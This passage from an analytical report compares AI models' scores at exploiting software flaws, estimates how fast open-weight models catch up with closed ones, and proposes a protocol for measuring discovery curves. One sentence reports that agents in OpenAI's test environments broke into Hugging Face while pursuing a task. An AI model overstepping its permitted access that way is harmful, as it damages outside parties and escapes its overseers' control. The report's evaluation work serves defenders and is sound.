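GLM-5.1 looks cheapest in the third column and is the most expensive in the fourth. (The paper gives no costs for Mythos.)

Scores have risen since then, but different sources did not run the test in the same way.

| Model | Where the score appeared | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Wang and colleagues | 13.4% |
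| Mythos Preview | Wang and colleagues | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber | 25.95% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | The same announcement | 39.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's tests of Astra | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Cyber | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | The same announcement | 48.5% |

According to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*, OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5 was almost twice the one in the original paper. Penligent reports that OpenAI ranked GPT-5.6-Cyber above GPT-5.5-Cyber on this test, yet GPT-5.6-Cyber's published score is lower. The settings must have changed, perhaps more than once. For Astra, OpenAI used a revised version that had 869 tasks and limited tokens instead of time. The safest comparison is between the two scores that OpenAI published together in November, when GPT-6-Cyber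 exploited about 50% more flaws than GPT-5.6-Cyber.

A curve would signal danger only if it showed a large rise under fixed settings, with standard defenses on and flaws too recent for the model to have read about. Tests on older flaws can overstate ability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses older V8 flaws, and 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with recent ones. OpenAI suspected that familiarity with the older flaws inflated the first score. The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap.

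Carlini and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. These are successful attempts, not different flaws, but such a large jump in a repeated experiment is close to what this signal should look like.

In the October run on Linux, OpenAI's agents exploited 55% of the flaws they had reproduced, or about 68% after allowing for repeats. Both figures are far higher than GPT-5.5's 11% on the kernel part of ExploitGym. The October run used a better model, but its agents had also searched specifically for flaws that would let a user take control, so the flaws they found were probably easier to exploit than the benchmark's.

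### How soon open-weight models catch up

An AI company can restrict access to its own model but not to an open-weight model that anyone can download. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the time before offensive capabilities become widely available a "defender's window". An evaluator could measure its length by recording when a closed model first finds a given number of flaws in a codebase at a given cost, and when an open-weight model first does the same.

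The delay before an open-weight model catches up with a closed one is alarming if it is shorter than the time defenders need to fix the flaws the closed model found. At their recent pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear Project Glasswing's backlog, so an open-weight model that caught up after one year could find many reported flaws that they had not yet fixed.

Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models matched closed ones "within months" at finding and validating flaws without human help. They graded systems by how much work people still had to do and how many of the results were correct. A model that finds ten flaws can earn the same grade as one that finds a thousand, so the lag of months does not yet measure the delay between discovery curves.

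On ExploitGym, the open-weight GLM-5.1 produced four exploits in the spring, while Mythos produced 157. By October, GLM-5.1's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn Mozilla's published fixes into attacks on Firefox in Epoch AI's experiments. Because that is a different task, the result is weak evidence of how large the remaining gap is. Running GLM-5.3 on ExploitGym with the spring settings would be more informative, though some of the benchmark's vulnerabilities may now be in the model's training data.

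Comparing models at only one budget can give a false alarm. An open-weight model may find the easy flaws as quickly as a closed one and then stop, while the closed model keeps finding harder ones. Comparing models per run can also miss a real threat, because a cheap open-weight model that finds half as many flaws per run may find just as many per dollar, and attackers can run it more often.

### What remains unmeasured

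Lbath and colleagues judged AI systems by the share of their reported results that were correct, because the flaws a system misses in real software are unknown. A system can therefore score very well while finding only a small part of the latent flaws. Lbath and colleagues also found that fixing flaws is the least measured part of the work, and treated the depletion of latent flaws as an open question.

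Their review of more than 300,000 public vulnerability records found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026 and that a larger share were critical or high severity. But the time from report to fix and from disclosure to attack had not changed noticeably. So far, the large gains in tests have not clearly sped up attacks on disclosed flaws. Zero-day attacks take longer to appear in these records. An earlier study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that such attacks lasted an average of 312 days before the flaw became public, so many that began in the autumn of 2026 would not show up until well into 2027.

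### A test that an evaluator could run

The following protocol would measure most of these signals in one experiment. The sizes are suggestions, and the costs assume about $20 a run, the upper limit implied by Anthropic's search of OpenBSD.

1. **Freeze the code.** Choose 100 files or entry points at random from the exposed parts of an important program, and give every model the same copy. Exclude flaws that are already public.

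2. **Fix the harness.** Use the same instructions, tools and token limit for every run, and switch off safeguards that would make a model refuse. Cut the test off from outside networks. Riley recalls that in July agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing a task.

3. **Search with the older model.** Run it 16 times on each target, starting afresh each time. This makes 1,600 runs and costs about $32,000.

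4. **Compare the models.** Give the older and the newer model another 16 runs each on every target, for about $64,000. Count only flaws that were missing from the first 1,600 runs.

5. **Test for speed.** On ten of the targets, give the older model 160 more runs each, for another $32,000. This shows whether ten times the effort would have let it match the newer one.

6. **Vary the length of runs.** Repeat part of the search with a quarter of the token limit and with four times as much. Several short runs may find different flaws from one long run at the same price.

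7. **Remove duplicates and check the rest.** Treat two reports as one flaw if a single fix stops both. People who do not know which model wrote a report should decide whether it is a real vulnerability. At the rates that Pesoli and colleagues used, checking 300 reports would cost between $15,000 and $150,000, possibly more than all the computing.

The main log is enough to draw a curve for smaller numbers of runs. If a model ran n times on each target and found flaw i in xᵢ of them, the expected number of distinct flaws in k runs per target is

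S(k) = Σ [1 − C(n − xᵢ, k) / C(n, k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k runs misses the flaw entirely. With n = 16 and k = 8, a flaw that turned up in one run counts as half a flaw, and one that turned up in two counts as 0.77. Using every possible choice of runs prevents a lucky early find from distorting the curve. Repeating the calculation on random selections of the targets would show how much the result depends on which ones the evaluator picked.

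The evaluator should decide what would count as an alarm before seeing the results. Suppose that in step 4 the older model finds five of the new flaws that the newer model misses, and the newer model finds 15 that the older one misses. If the models were equally good and the finds independent, a split at least that favourable to the newer model would happen about 2% of the time. That is reasonable evidence of an improvement, but only step 5 can show whether spending more money could have produced the same improvement earlier. It would also be worth fitting growth models to the first eight runs per target and checking which of them predict the next eight.

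Maintainers should receive the validated flaws straight away, with fixes where possible. The evaluator can keep the full list and check it a year later against the flaws that other people have since reported in the same frozen code. The share of those that the newer model had already found would roughly indicate what fraction of flaws the model finds. This estimate would be too high if the other people had used similar models, and too low if they had concentrated on kinds of flaw that the test did not cover.
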